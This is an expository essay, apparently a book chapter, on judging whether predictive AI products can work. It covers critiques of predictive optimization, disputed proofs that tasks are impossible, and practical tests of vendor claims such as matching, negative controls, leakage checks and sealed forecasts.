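| Share of new parents it found | 66% | 64% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child (PPV) | 91% | 55% |
| F1 score, which combines the two | 0.76 | 0.59 |

A version of life2vec adapted to the Dutch registers scored 0.57, and so did a language model that read people's life histories as text. Neither beat the winner, a conventional method that combines many decision trees. A basic model that used facts such as age, education and partnership scored only 0.19 on the registers, so the complex models predicted much better here.

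Sample size was not the main obstacle. The best register model hardly improved once it had more than about 100,000 people to learn from. The survey did better with far fewer people because it asked them whether and when they wanted children. A model that used only the answers to this question scored 0.64. (The two columns are not quite comparable, since more of the people in the survey had children, but the survey model also made smaller errors when both models predicted the same people.)

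Sivak and colleagues estimated how much of the remaining error is due to chance by simulating a population in which everyone's wishes about having children were known and never changed. Luck still affected how soon couples who wanted a child conceived, some pregnancies failed, and so did some contraception. Even with everyone's wishes known, the best possible score on the registers was between 0.88 and 0.96, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception.

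The real models fell well short of this ceiling, so the simulated chance events do not explain most of their errors. Better questions might close part of the gap. But the simulation leaves out other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job, so the true ceiling is probably lower.

### Against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) comes close to saying that such results mean nobody should use forecasts to make decisions about individuals. The paper uses "predictive optimization" to mean systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. COMPAS, which scores defendants, fits this definition, but Geolitica doesn't, because it forecasts where crimes will happen.

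"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight important kinds of tools that predict people's futures to make decisions about them, including tools for hiring, lending and investigating families. The eight come from 47 possible examples found in a search of 387 reports, articles and web pages. The paper raises seven objections to such tools, one of which is that social outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, could draw on 137 facts about the defendant, but a simple formula using two facts was nearly as accurate.

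Several of the others would apply even if the predictions were accurate:

- **A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.** Software may correctly predict that a student will leave college, but tutoring won't help if the student is moving to another city. A decision can also change the outcome, as when a higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.
- **The software may predict the wrong thing.** ImpactPro, a tool for finding patients who need extra care, predicted their medical costs. People with poor access to health care can be very sick and still cost little.
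- **People change their behavior.** Once applicants know that software reads their résumés, they fill them with keywords from the job description.

The remaining objections are that the software may be used on a different population from the one it learned from, that its error rates may differ between groups, and that a decision is hard to appeal when nobody can explain it.

Supporters of such tools have two main replies. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some decisions need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real case like this among the tools they studied. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argue that the usual alternative, a fixed rule such as an income limit, is crude and that officials rarely test whether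 it works. Wang and colleagues agree that this is often true, but note that officials could test their rules and that a simple formula can often match the accuracy of machine learning.

The seven objections do not prove impossibility. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems because they were important and well documented, so they can't represent every possible system, and for many of the objections the evidence about a particular tool is partial or circumstantial. They accept that some applications might overcome all seven problems, and that others, such as targeted travel advertisements, do little harm. Their 2023 draft calls such systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that a developer must answer the objections with evidence before anyone uses the system.

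The presumption is reasonable for a tool that can send someone to jail, but a judge who sets bail without one also has to predict what the defendant will do, and has the same trouble with unforeseeable events. So the tool's accuracy has to be compared with that of the judge or rule it would replace. Where nobody can predict well, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, such as giving college places at random to applicants who meet a minimum standard. They doubt that a lottery would suit bail.

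### Individuals and groups

A forecast can be useful to a city even if it is nearly useless for judging one family. Suppose a model sorts families into two equal groups, and 11% of the high-risk group and 1% of the low-risk group will be evicted. The model's R² would be about 0.04, close to the best result for eviction in the Fragile Families Challenge.

The city can expect about 110 evictions in the high-risk group. If evictions are independent of one another, the number will very probably lie between 90 and 130, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 1,000 families. A recession would hit many families at once and could make the forecast badly wrong. But the model can't identify which families will be evicted, and any particular family in the group has an 89% chance of keeping its home.

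If the city offers advice on rent to everyone in the high-risk group, it reaches 110 of the 120 families that would otherwise be evicted while contacting half of all the families. The other 890 families in the group lose little from advice they didn't need. If a landlord uses the same model to turn tenants away, those 890 families are refused a home because of an eviction that would never have happened. Even the city's plan works only if the advice prevents evictions, and the city would need a separate trial to find that out.

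## When has a task been wrongly called impossible?

Machines now routinely do several tasks that experts once declared impossible. Some of those experts relied on a proof that didn't cover the task, and others relied only on earlier failed attempts. Sellers of products that can't work can cite these mistakes to answer their critics.

### A proof about the wrong data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues announced a proof that machine learning cannot produce human-level AI in any practical amount of time. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program could reproduce it. But they claim that finding this program from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow astronomically as situations become more complex.

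They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. Dr. Ingenia gets perfect data, namely as many examples as needed of a situation and something a person might do in it. The goal is a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that responds as a person might at least slightly more often than random responses would. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviors and *B*ₛ the set a person might show in situation *s*, the program must give a human-like response with a probability of at least

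|*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε.

The margin ε can shrink as descriptions of situations get longer, but not too fast. Dr. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that finding out which is true is intractable. The argument then runs as follows:

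1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviors".
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists, and otherwise none does.
4. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so the fast learning method can't exist.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) disputes the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behavior, but the strings and labels can come from any process that a computer can sample efficiently. The method could therefore work on human behavior and fail on these strings without contradiction.

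Human behavior has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For example, chess players nearly always follow the rules. But van Rooij and colleagues never define mathematically what makes behavior human, so their proof can't use this structure. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "human behavior" in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and "prove" that no program can feasibly learn to classify them. Programs have done this since 2012. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

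The proof does show that no fast method can learn *every* pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists had known, roughly, since the 1980s. But the particular problem that matters can be easy even if the class it belongs to is intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues do write in their appendix that the method must work "regardless of the distribution" of the data. The proof can work with that requirement, but it is then about the ability to learn anything at all, which human-level AI doesn't need. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has also stressed that the data in the proof are not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample them efficiently. That condition still allows text that no person would write and the output of cryptographic functions designed to be irreversible.

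One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm by hand, including ones whose results nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper to do this, and that learning may become easy if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, prediction is impossible, but nobody expects an AI to succeed at it.

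Results like this one assume that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if this assumption meant no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, our own evolution would have been an astronomically unlikely accident. This is a good reply to the claim that such beings are infeasible by any route, but a weaker one to van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution didn't learn from records of human behavior.

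None of this proves that machine learning will produce human-level AI, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. More capable AI wouldn't settle the dispute, because the theorem is about behaving like a person, and a system can be very capable without doing that. Van Rooij and colleagues also write that people who find their AI very human-like aren't testing it critically enough. That makes their conclusion hard to refute by experiment, since they can always say the test was too easy.

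### A limit that nobody had proved

Children learn to multiply long numbers by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about *n*² steps for two numbers of *n* digits. Around 1960 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could be fundamentally faster. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found such a method within a week.

Karatsuba's method replaces four multiplications with three. For 23 × 41, the three are 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. The middle part of the answer is 25 − 8 − 3 = 14, so the result is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. Repeatedly splitting long numbers in half this way reduces the work to about *n*^1.58 steps.

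In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers and conjectured that the true limit was about *n* log *n* steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that reached that limit in 2019. Harvey wrote in an October 2026 note that *n* log *n* was widely believed to be the best possible. By then OpenAI had published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer steps than this supposed limit, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026).

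This did not contradict any theorem, because nobody had ever proved that *n* log *n* steps were necessary. OpenAI did prove a minimum for a related problem, the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves. Engineers had used an *n* log *n* method for it since the 1960s. According to Andreas Maier's "The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims..." (December 2026), OpenAI proved that about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations are enough, and that no algorithm of the standard type can use fewer. People can rely on this minimum, at least for that type of algorithm.

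### A theorem about one design

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about an early kind of neural network. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the sum is above a threshold.

Suppose a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, should output "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1. It multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the sum is larger than a threshold *t*. Each input alone must produce a "yes", so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both larger than *t*. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be "no", so *t* can't be negative. Therefore *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also larger than *t*, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1, no matter how it is trained.

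Three perceptrons in two layers can do it. One detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the third outputs "yes" if the first is on and the second is off.

Minsky and Papert knew that more layers could remove such limits, but there was no good way to train networks with several layers. They expected the extension to be "sterile", which they presented as an intuition. Guerzhoy notes that people often describe the book as correctly proving a limit of single-layer perceptrons, but that it can also be read as claiming that even networks with several layers could never handle complex tasks at a practical size. The book's proofs are still correct, but in the 1980s researchers popularized a method for training all the layers at once, and today's language models have many layers.

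### A method nobody had thought of

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher, was one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation. In a 1960 survey of the field, he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, and based his case on one sentence, "The box was in the pen."

In Bar-Hillel's story, a boy finds his toy box in the pen. Readers understand that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A translator has to work this out too, since most languages use different words for the two. Bar-Hillel argued that no program anyone could imagine would get this right, because it would need to know how big boxes and pens are, and in the end nearly everything else that people know. He called the idea of giving a machine such a "universal encyclopedia" "utterly chimerical".

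Bar-Hillel was right that good translation requires knowledge of the world. But he assumed that somebody would have to write that knowledge down for the machine. Language models pick up much of it from ordinary text and have no trouble with his example sentence, which he could hardly have foreseen in 1960. Still, human translators were already choosing the right word from the same text, so the task was clearly possible for something, and he had shown only that nobody knew how to make a computer do it.

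In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller similarly argued that correctly completing "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 could not do, was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns from text alone. As Guerzhoy recounts, GPT-3, a larger model of the same type, soon appeared to prove them wrong.

### What AI can do now

Raji and colleagues made a different kind of misjudgment in 2022 when they called the fear that people might lose control of a highly intelligent AI "extremely premature". They argued that people with this fear assume the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated goal, while many real products didn't work at all.

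Four years later, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. It is no longer premature to ask whether people will lose control of AI, though these abilities don't settle the question.

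Some critics still consider general AI impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that human beings are complex systems whose behavior no model we can build will capture. They dismiss rising test scores partly because models may have seen the questions in training. But models can't have memorized solutions to the open problems they solved, because no solutions existed. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is mainly about how machines handle open-ended, changing environments. Mathematics is weak evidence about that, but the argument also has little bearing on a product with a narrow task.

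Progress in one area doesn't make every product possible. For example, an AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis still can't predict a fair lottery.

### "Not yet"

Sellers can make the opposite mistake and treat every failure as temporary. Sharma reports that many people in research, industry and the general public see the problems of emotion recognition as "a hurdle, not a wall". Some researchers propose to solve these problems with better data. The US standards agency NIST has called some emotion recognition software "emerging experimental" work. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, recommended banning the software in federal law enforcement but opposed a complete ban because of possible benefits that "warrant further research".

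"Not yet" would have been the right answer to Bar-Hillel, and it can be a good reason to fund research. But it is a poor defense of a product already on sale, because a seller who says it admits that the product doesn't do what the advertisement promises. Sellers can also use it to excuse any number of failures, unless they say in advance what result would show that the idea doesn't work.

If a task seems impossible only because nobody has found a method, a better model may help. This happened with translation and with detectors of AI-written text, which did much better than many people expected.

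It is harder to judge whether a task is impossible when the data it needs is missing. Researchers could still collect some missing data, such as people's plans to have children, but nobody can compile a complete list of unreported assaults.

A better model is still a program, so it can't answer an undecidable question in every case. Its error rate also can't fall below the Bayes error unless the seller adds new inputs.

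Critics should be careful about claiming that the inputs lack information, because software can find what people overlook, as it did in the photos from a dating site. To prove that information is missing, a critic has to show that cases with different answers produce the same or nearly the same input, and that this happens often enough to matter.

If a model's target is invalid, improving the model can make things worse. Software that is supposed to detect criminality may get better at predicting convictions, and its rising accuracy will make the false claim that it detects criminality look more convincing.

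So better models may well recognize more of the emotions that people put into words, but no future model that sees only the face can distinguish two scowls that look the same.

### Questions for anyone who says "never"

- What exactly is the task, and how would we know that a system had done it?
- Is there a proof, or only a record of failed attempts?
- Does the proof use anything specific to this task? If not, would it also rule out something that machines already do?
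- Does the argument cover every possible system, or only one design?
- Does it rule out a system that is usually right, or one that may abstain?
- Can a person, or another machine, already do the task from the same inputs?
- If something is missing, is it a method, data that somebody could still collect, or information that the inputs can never contain?

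## Which tests can expose such a system before it is deployed?

A buyer can check an advertised claim without settling whether the task is impossible. If a product fails a fair test, the claim about that product is false, but another system might still succeed. Showing that no system could succeed takes an argument about the task itself, whereas a single system that does the task shows that it is possible. Before a good score counts as success, someone has to check that the system got it by doing the task, and most of the tests below check this.

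### How many cases a test needs

It can take very few cases to refute a bold claim. Suppose a seller advertises 98% accuracy, and a buyer tries the product on 20 randomly chosen cases and finds five errors. If the product were truly 98% accurate, the probability of exactly *k* errors would be

C(20, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 20. Adding this up for five or more errors gives about 0.00004, or 1 in 26,000. The buyer can safely reject the claim.

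The same 20 cases say little about how accurate the product really is. It got 75% of them right, but its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 51% to 91%. To estimate an accuracy of about *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m²*

cases. For an accuracy near 50% and a margin of five percentage points, that is about 384 cases. For a margin of one point it is about 9,600.

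Confirming high accuracy takes more work than refuting it. A product has to get 149 cases right in a row before a buyer can be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 98%.

These numbers apply separately to the cases the product should flag and the cases it should not. If 1 traveler in 1,000 lies, a random sample would need about 384,000 travelers to include 384 liars. Testers therefore usually collect the rare cases separately and calculate the PPV from the real base rate. This saves a lot of time, but the two groups may then differ in ways that have nothing to do with the task.

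### Compare it with something simple

A score means little until the buyer knows what a trivial method would score on the same cases. That method could be always giving the most common answer, using two or three obvious facts, or asking the person.

During the pandemic, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough, so that anyone with a phone could take a test. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) reviewed this work in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* and found 93 papers with encouraging results, 44 of which reported a score above 0.90, usually an AUC. They then ran a much larger study for the UK government, using recordings from 67,842 people who had taken a laboratory test, 23,514 of whom were infected. Each person read out a sentence, exhaled sharply and coughed. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance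 so they couldn't choose the most flattering one afterwards.

The researchers also trained a simple program on questionnaire answers about facts such as symptoms, age and smoking. They tested both programs on a group chosen to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of the others had symptoms. The AUC was 0.757 with the questionnaire, 0.733 with the recordings and 0.787 with both. The recordings therefore contained some information, but a few free questions worked slightly better.

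### Match on confounders

Coppock and colleagues would have reported a much better result if they had tested their software the way earlier studies did. On a random sample of their volunteers, it had an AUC of 0.846.

The reason was how people had joined the study. Most of the infected volunteers had taken a test because they felt ill, while many of the uninfected ones came from a survey that tested people at random. Symptoms were therefore much more strongly correlated with infection in the study (0.66) than they would be in a random sample of the population with 2% infected (0.15). Software could do well just by recognizing people who sounded ill.

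Matching removes a confounder from the test data. Suppose 80 of 100 infected people in a study cough, and 20 of 100 uninfected people do. Software that detects only coughing is right 80% of the time. A tester then pairs infected people who cough with uninfected people who cough, and does the same for people who don't cough, which gives 20 pairs of each kind. Coughing is now equally common in both groups, so the same software is right only half the time. The tester has to discard 120 of the 200 people, so it helps to plan the matching before recruiting anyone.

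Coppock and colleagues matched infected and uninfected people on age group, gender, symptoms and how they joined the study, which left 907 in each group. After matching, the AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.619, and it was 0.621 among people who joined later.

Even the remaining 0.12 above chance may not come from the virus, because a tester can match people only on details that somebody noted. The researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. Nothing in these replacements could come from an infection, so a classifier's score should have dropped to 0.5, but their simplest classifier dropped only from 0.60 to 0.55. They took this as inconclusive evidence that differences nobody had noted, such as background noise, were helping it.

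Matching can also remove part of a real signal. COVID-19 makes people cough, so software that picks up coughing is partly detecting the disease. The matched score shows only whether a recording reveals anything beyond the symptoms people can report themselves. That is the right measure for a screening app, but it might not be for a device meant for patients who can't speak.

### Remove what the system should need

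A negative control is a test that a working system should fail. The journalist Hilke Schellmann ran a simple one on automated phone interview software that scored applicants' English. Schellmann spoke to it only in German or Chinese, and it still produced "English competency" scores, according to *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022).

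Finding out what a system relies on can take more work when it analyses medical images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of network that several groups had trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Like those groups, they took the images of infected and uninfected patients from different sources. The 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 others came from one American hospital. The network could therefore tell the two groups apart by any consistent difference between the sources, such as the way a hospital labels its images.

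The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on images from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then used software that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. It often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small markers that show the patient's left or right side.

To check this, they swapped the markers between images. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the network's estimate that the patient was infected, and a marker typical of the other images lowered it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect, which rules out that any edit would have changed the estimate as much.

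A buyer can't always inspect how a product like this works, but anyone who can submit images can test it by blacking out the lungs. If the accuracy stays high, the product isn't detecting lung disease, but even if it falls, the product could still be using a shortcut. Zhang, Griner and colleagues showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) that networks can use an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings and affect the lungs as much as the rest of the image.

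Testing at another hospital can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If more men than women are infected at every hospital, a network can gain some accuracy at all of them by recognizing men.

Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reported evidence that multiple hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net. It was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

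### Look for leaked answers

Data leakage means that a test contains information the system would not have in real use. In one study, for example, a model predicted high blood pressure from a list of the patient's medicines, which included drugs for high blood pressure. Leakage also happens when images of the same patient are in both the training data and the test, or when a model meant to forecast 2015 was trained on data from 2016.

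In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that had found leakage and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts don't show what share of all papers have leakage, because they come from a search for reviews that reported problems.

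Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models were far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All four papers had leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did about as well as logistic regression.

Some leakage is hard to see. Suppose a researcher has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 measurements of each patient, all of them coin tosses. The researcher picks the measurement that best matches the diagnoses. With so many to choose from, the best will match for about 69 of the 100 patients. If the researcher then splits the patients into a training group and a test group, the measurement will look good in both, because the researcher chose it using all 100 patients.

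Even data cleaning can introduce leakage. In 2020 a group led by Rob Knight at the University of California San Diego reported that models could distinguish types of cancer from traces of microbes in tumors and blood, most with 95% to 100% accuracy. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues reexamined the raw data and found two serious errors.

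Most of the DNA that Knight's group had identified as microbial was human. The group had compared DNA fragments with a database that lacked the human genome but contained bacterial genomes contaminated with human DNA. It had reported an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* per bladder cancer sample, but Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

The other error was in normalization, a step meant to remove differences between batches of samples. The most important input for recognizing one type of adrenal cancer was *Hepandensovirus*, a virus of shrimp. The raw data showed no trace of it in any of the 79 samples of that cancer or in nearly all of the other samples. But normalization turned the zeros into other numbers, and 71 of the 79 samples got the value 3.078874655. Only 77 of the other 17,546 samples got a value that low, so a program could recognize the cancer from this number without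 any information about microbes. Anyone who had checked this input in the raw data would have seen that nearly all its values were zero.

In February 2024 Knight's group defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. That June, *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper with the agreement of all its authors, as reported in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). By then other papers had cited it 610 times. Knight had co-founded Micronoma to develop cancer tests from the findings, and the company had raised $17.5 million by August 2023, according to MDedge's *The Long, Controversial Search for a ‘Cancer Microbiome’*.

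Microbes may still help to diagnose cancer, despite the retraction. A later study, *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, found many of the reported links unreliable, but also showed that one bacterium makes oral cancer cells grow faster in the laboratory.

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that researchers fill in a form with 21 questions about possible leakage. A buyer can ask the seller to answer the same questions, but nobody can verify the answers without rerunning the analysis. The buyer can more easily ask when each input becomes available in real use and test the product on cases the seller has never had.

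### Change something that shouldn't matter

If a product measures a lasting trait, its score shouldn't change when someone saves the same résumé in another file format. This test doesn't require knowing the person's true score, so it works even for traits that nobody can measure directly.

Rhea and colleagues ran such an audit on Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from a résumé or a social media profile. They recruited 94 graduate students at New York University and submitted several versions of their documents between November 2020 and September 2021. Then they measured how closely the rankings of applicants from two versions matched. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. They required at least 0.90, the "bare minimum" given in a standard textbook for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

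| Change | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Different file format | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Link to LinkedIn profile added to résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |

Each range covers the different personality traits. The last figure for Humantic AI is based on only 27 people, because the other résumés mentioned LinkedIn. The résumés with added links went through the software about four months after the others, so changes to the software or to people's profiles may explain part of that difference.

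Crystal's scores for one trait, "steadiness", roughly doubled for some students and roughly halved for others when they submitted a PDF instead of plain text. Once Humantic AI had processed an email address together with a LinkedIn profile, it assigned the same personality as before to a page containing only that address.

Both companies let employers compare applicants scored from a résumé with applicants scored from a LinkedIn profile, so it is fair to expect the same person to get similar scores from either, even though the documents are different.

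Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting in Germany tested software from the Munich company Retorio that assesses job applicants' personalities on video. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, adding a bookshelf to the background or wearing glasses changed the results.

Instability is reason enough to reject a product, but a product can be stable and still not work, since software that scored applicants by the number of letters in their names would pass every one of these tests. Audits like this are affordable. Rhea and colleagues spent about $3,000 in total on subscriptions to the two products.

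### Shuffle the labels

In a label-shuffling test, the tester randomly reassigns the right answers among the cases and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of inputs and the training. Shuffling breaks any real link between the inputs and the answers, so the score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, information about the test answers is leaking into the procedure.

In the example with 10,000 coin tosses, the researcher would again find a measurement that agrees with about 69 of the 100 shuffled diagnoses, which would reveal the mistake. But the diagnoses have to be shuffled before the researcher chooses the measurement, because otherwise the agreement falls to about 50 and the original result looks real.

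Shuffling does not expose confounders, which is why Wu and Zhang's classifier of "criminal" faces could pass this test.

A buyer usually can't retrain a product but can still use shuffling to check whether its results could be luck. Suppose a company hires 20 people, 10 of whom turn out well, and the software had recommended 10 of the 20, including 7 of the good ones. If the company randomly shuffles the outcomes among the 20 people many times, the software's picks will include 7 or more good hires in about 9% of the shuffles, so the original result is weaker evidence than it may seem.

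### Forecast what hasn't happened yet

One test is to have the system predict outcomes that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak. The seller gives the predictions to someone neither side controls, and nobody opens them until the outcomes are known. The seller may not change the software in the meantime, and every prediction counts toward the result.

There should be only one list of predictions. A swindler could send 1,024 people a forecast of whether a share price will rise, telling half "up" and half "down", and then continue only with those who got the correct forecast. After ten rounds, one person will have seen ten correct forecasts in a row.

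Checking a lottery app's predictions against future draws takes only a few weeks. This test is harder to use when the forecast can change the outcome, as when a crime forecast determines where police patrol. It also won't expose a confounder that persists in the new data. For example, software that recognizes people who sound ill would do just as well on new volunteers, as long as they joined the study in the same way.

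### Estimating the best possible score

After a product fails, a buyer may want to know whether a better version could succeed. An estimate of the Bayes error would help, and there are several ways to get one.

One method copies the answer from the most similar known case. Suppose that 80% of the cases with a certain input are positive. The best rule answers "positive" and is wrong 20% of the time. The copying method is wrong whenever the two cases differ, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with enough data and two classes, the error *N* of the copying method and the Bayes error *E* satisfy

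*E* ≤ *N* ≤ 2*E*(1 − *E*).

If the copying method has enough data and is still wrong 32% of the time, the Bayes error is between 20% and 32%. But "enough" can be an enormous amount. For a video with millions of pixels, the most similar known case may be another applicant with the same wallpaper, and the method then makes the task look harder than it is.

Another approach is to train a model on more and more data and see where its error stops falling. The model of Dutch births hardly improved once it had been trained on data from about 100,000 people. Such a plateau shows the limit of one type of model with one set of inputs, and a different type may do much better.

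Researchers can also ask several experts about each case, but disagreement among the experts doesn't establish how often software must be wrong. If seven of ten radiologists see a tumor and three don't, it doesn't follow that any answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, because a biopsy might show that the three were right, and software might find what they saw.

All these methods measure the dataset, including its faults. In the X-ray collection that DeGrave and colleagues copied, the estimated Bayes error would be close to zero, because the source of an image reveals its label. Wrong labels raise the estimate. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector will seem to be wrong 10% of the time.

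No estimate can rule out a pattern that nobody has found. Answers produced by a secret code would look random under all these methods, although anyone with the key could predict them perfectly. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to question an advertisement, but it doesn't prove the task impossible.

### A test plan for a video interview product

A fictional company sells software that scores applicants for call center jobs from a five-minute video interview. The company claims that the software scores the quality of their answers, and that a randomly chosen good hire will outscore a randomly chosen poor hire 80% of the time (an AUC of 0.80).

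The employer doesn't have to understand how the software works. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) point out in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* that doctors often don't know how a drug works either. They argue that machine learning developers could learn from how medicine establishes that a drug is reliable.

Before starting, the employer writes down that a good hire is someone who solves more customers' problems in their first six months than the median new hire, according to call records. It uses call records instead of managers' opinions, which would be easier to collect, because a confident manner may raise a manager's opinion of someone as well as the software's score. Every applicant gets the same questions, and two trained interviewers also rate the answers. *AVI-Personality* (2026), which presents a dataset of video interviews, stresses that without structured interviews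 and reliable human ratings, software may score superficial behavior.

The employer also writes down when it will stop.

| Stage | What the employer does | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Irrelevant changes | Submits interviews with 50 volunteers, then the same videos with a bookshelf added, with dimmer light and in another file format | Any correlation with the original scores is below 0.90 |
| 2. Negative control | Has the volunteers record a second interview and also read out a weather report | The weather report predicts the first interview's scores as well as the second interview does |
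| 3. Early forecast | Compares sealed scores with results for the first 100 hires | AUC is below 0.65 |
| 4. Full forecast | Does the same for 400 hires, and adds the scores to the interviewers' ratings | AUC is below 0.75, or the scores improve the ratings' AUC by less than 0.05 |

The first two stages take a few weeks and need no hires. The employer runs them from an ordinary customer account, because a seller who knows about a test can treat it differently. (Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate, but Rhea and colleagues declined.)

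A good product should rarely fail by chance. If the true correlation in stage 1 is 0.95, the measured correlation will fall below 0.90 less than 1% of the time. In stage 3, a product with a true AUC of 0.80 will almost never score below 0.65, while a worthless one will score below it about 99% of the time. In stage 4, a product as good as advertised fails the 0.75 limit about 1% of the time, and one with a true AUC of 0.70 fails it about 97% of the time. The 0.05 in the last row reflects a business decision about how much improvement is worth paying for.

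During the forecast, the employer hires people as it always has, and nobody there sees the software's scores. Otherwise managers might give high scorers better training, and might not hire low scorers, so nobody could check whether the software was wrong about them. The result still covers only people the employer would normally hire. To learn about the others, the employer would have to hire some of them too. Large trials with real applicants are feasible, since Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned over 3,000 job applicants to different interview formats or a control group.

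If the product passes, the employer repeats the calculation among hires who share an age group and first language and used the same kind of camera. A large drop in the AUC would mean that the software had mostly been sorting people by age, first language and camera type.

The employer may stop the test early only if the results are bad. An employer who checks the results after every new hire, and stops as soon as they look good, is quite likely to buy a worthless product. The same problem arises if the product fails and the seller asks to test a new version on the same 400 people. Those people's results are no longer secret, so the new version has to start again at stage 1 and make its forecasts for new hires.

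## What shows after deployment that a system does not work?

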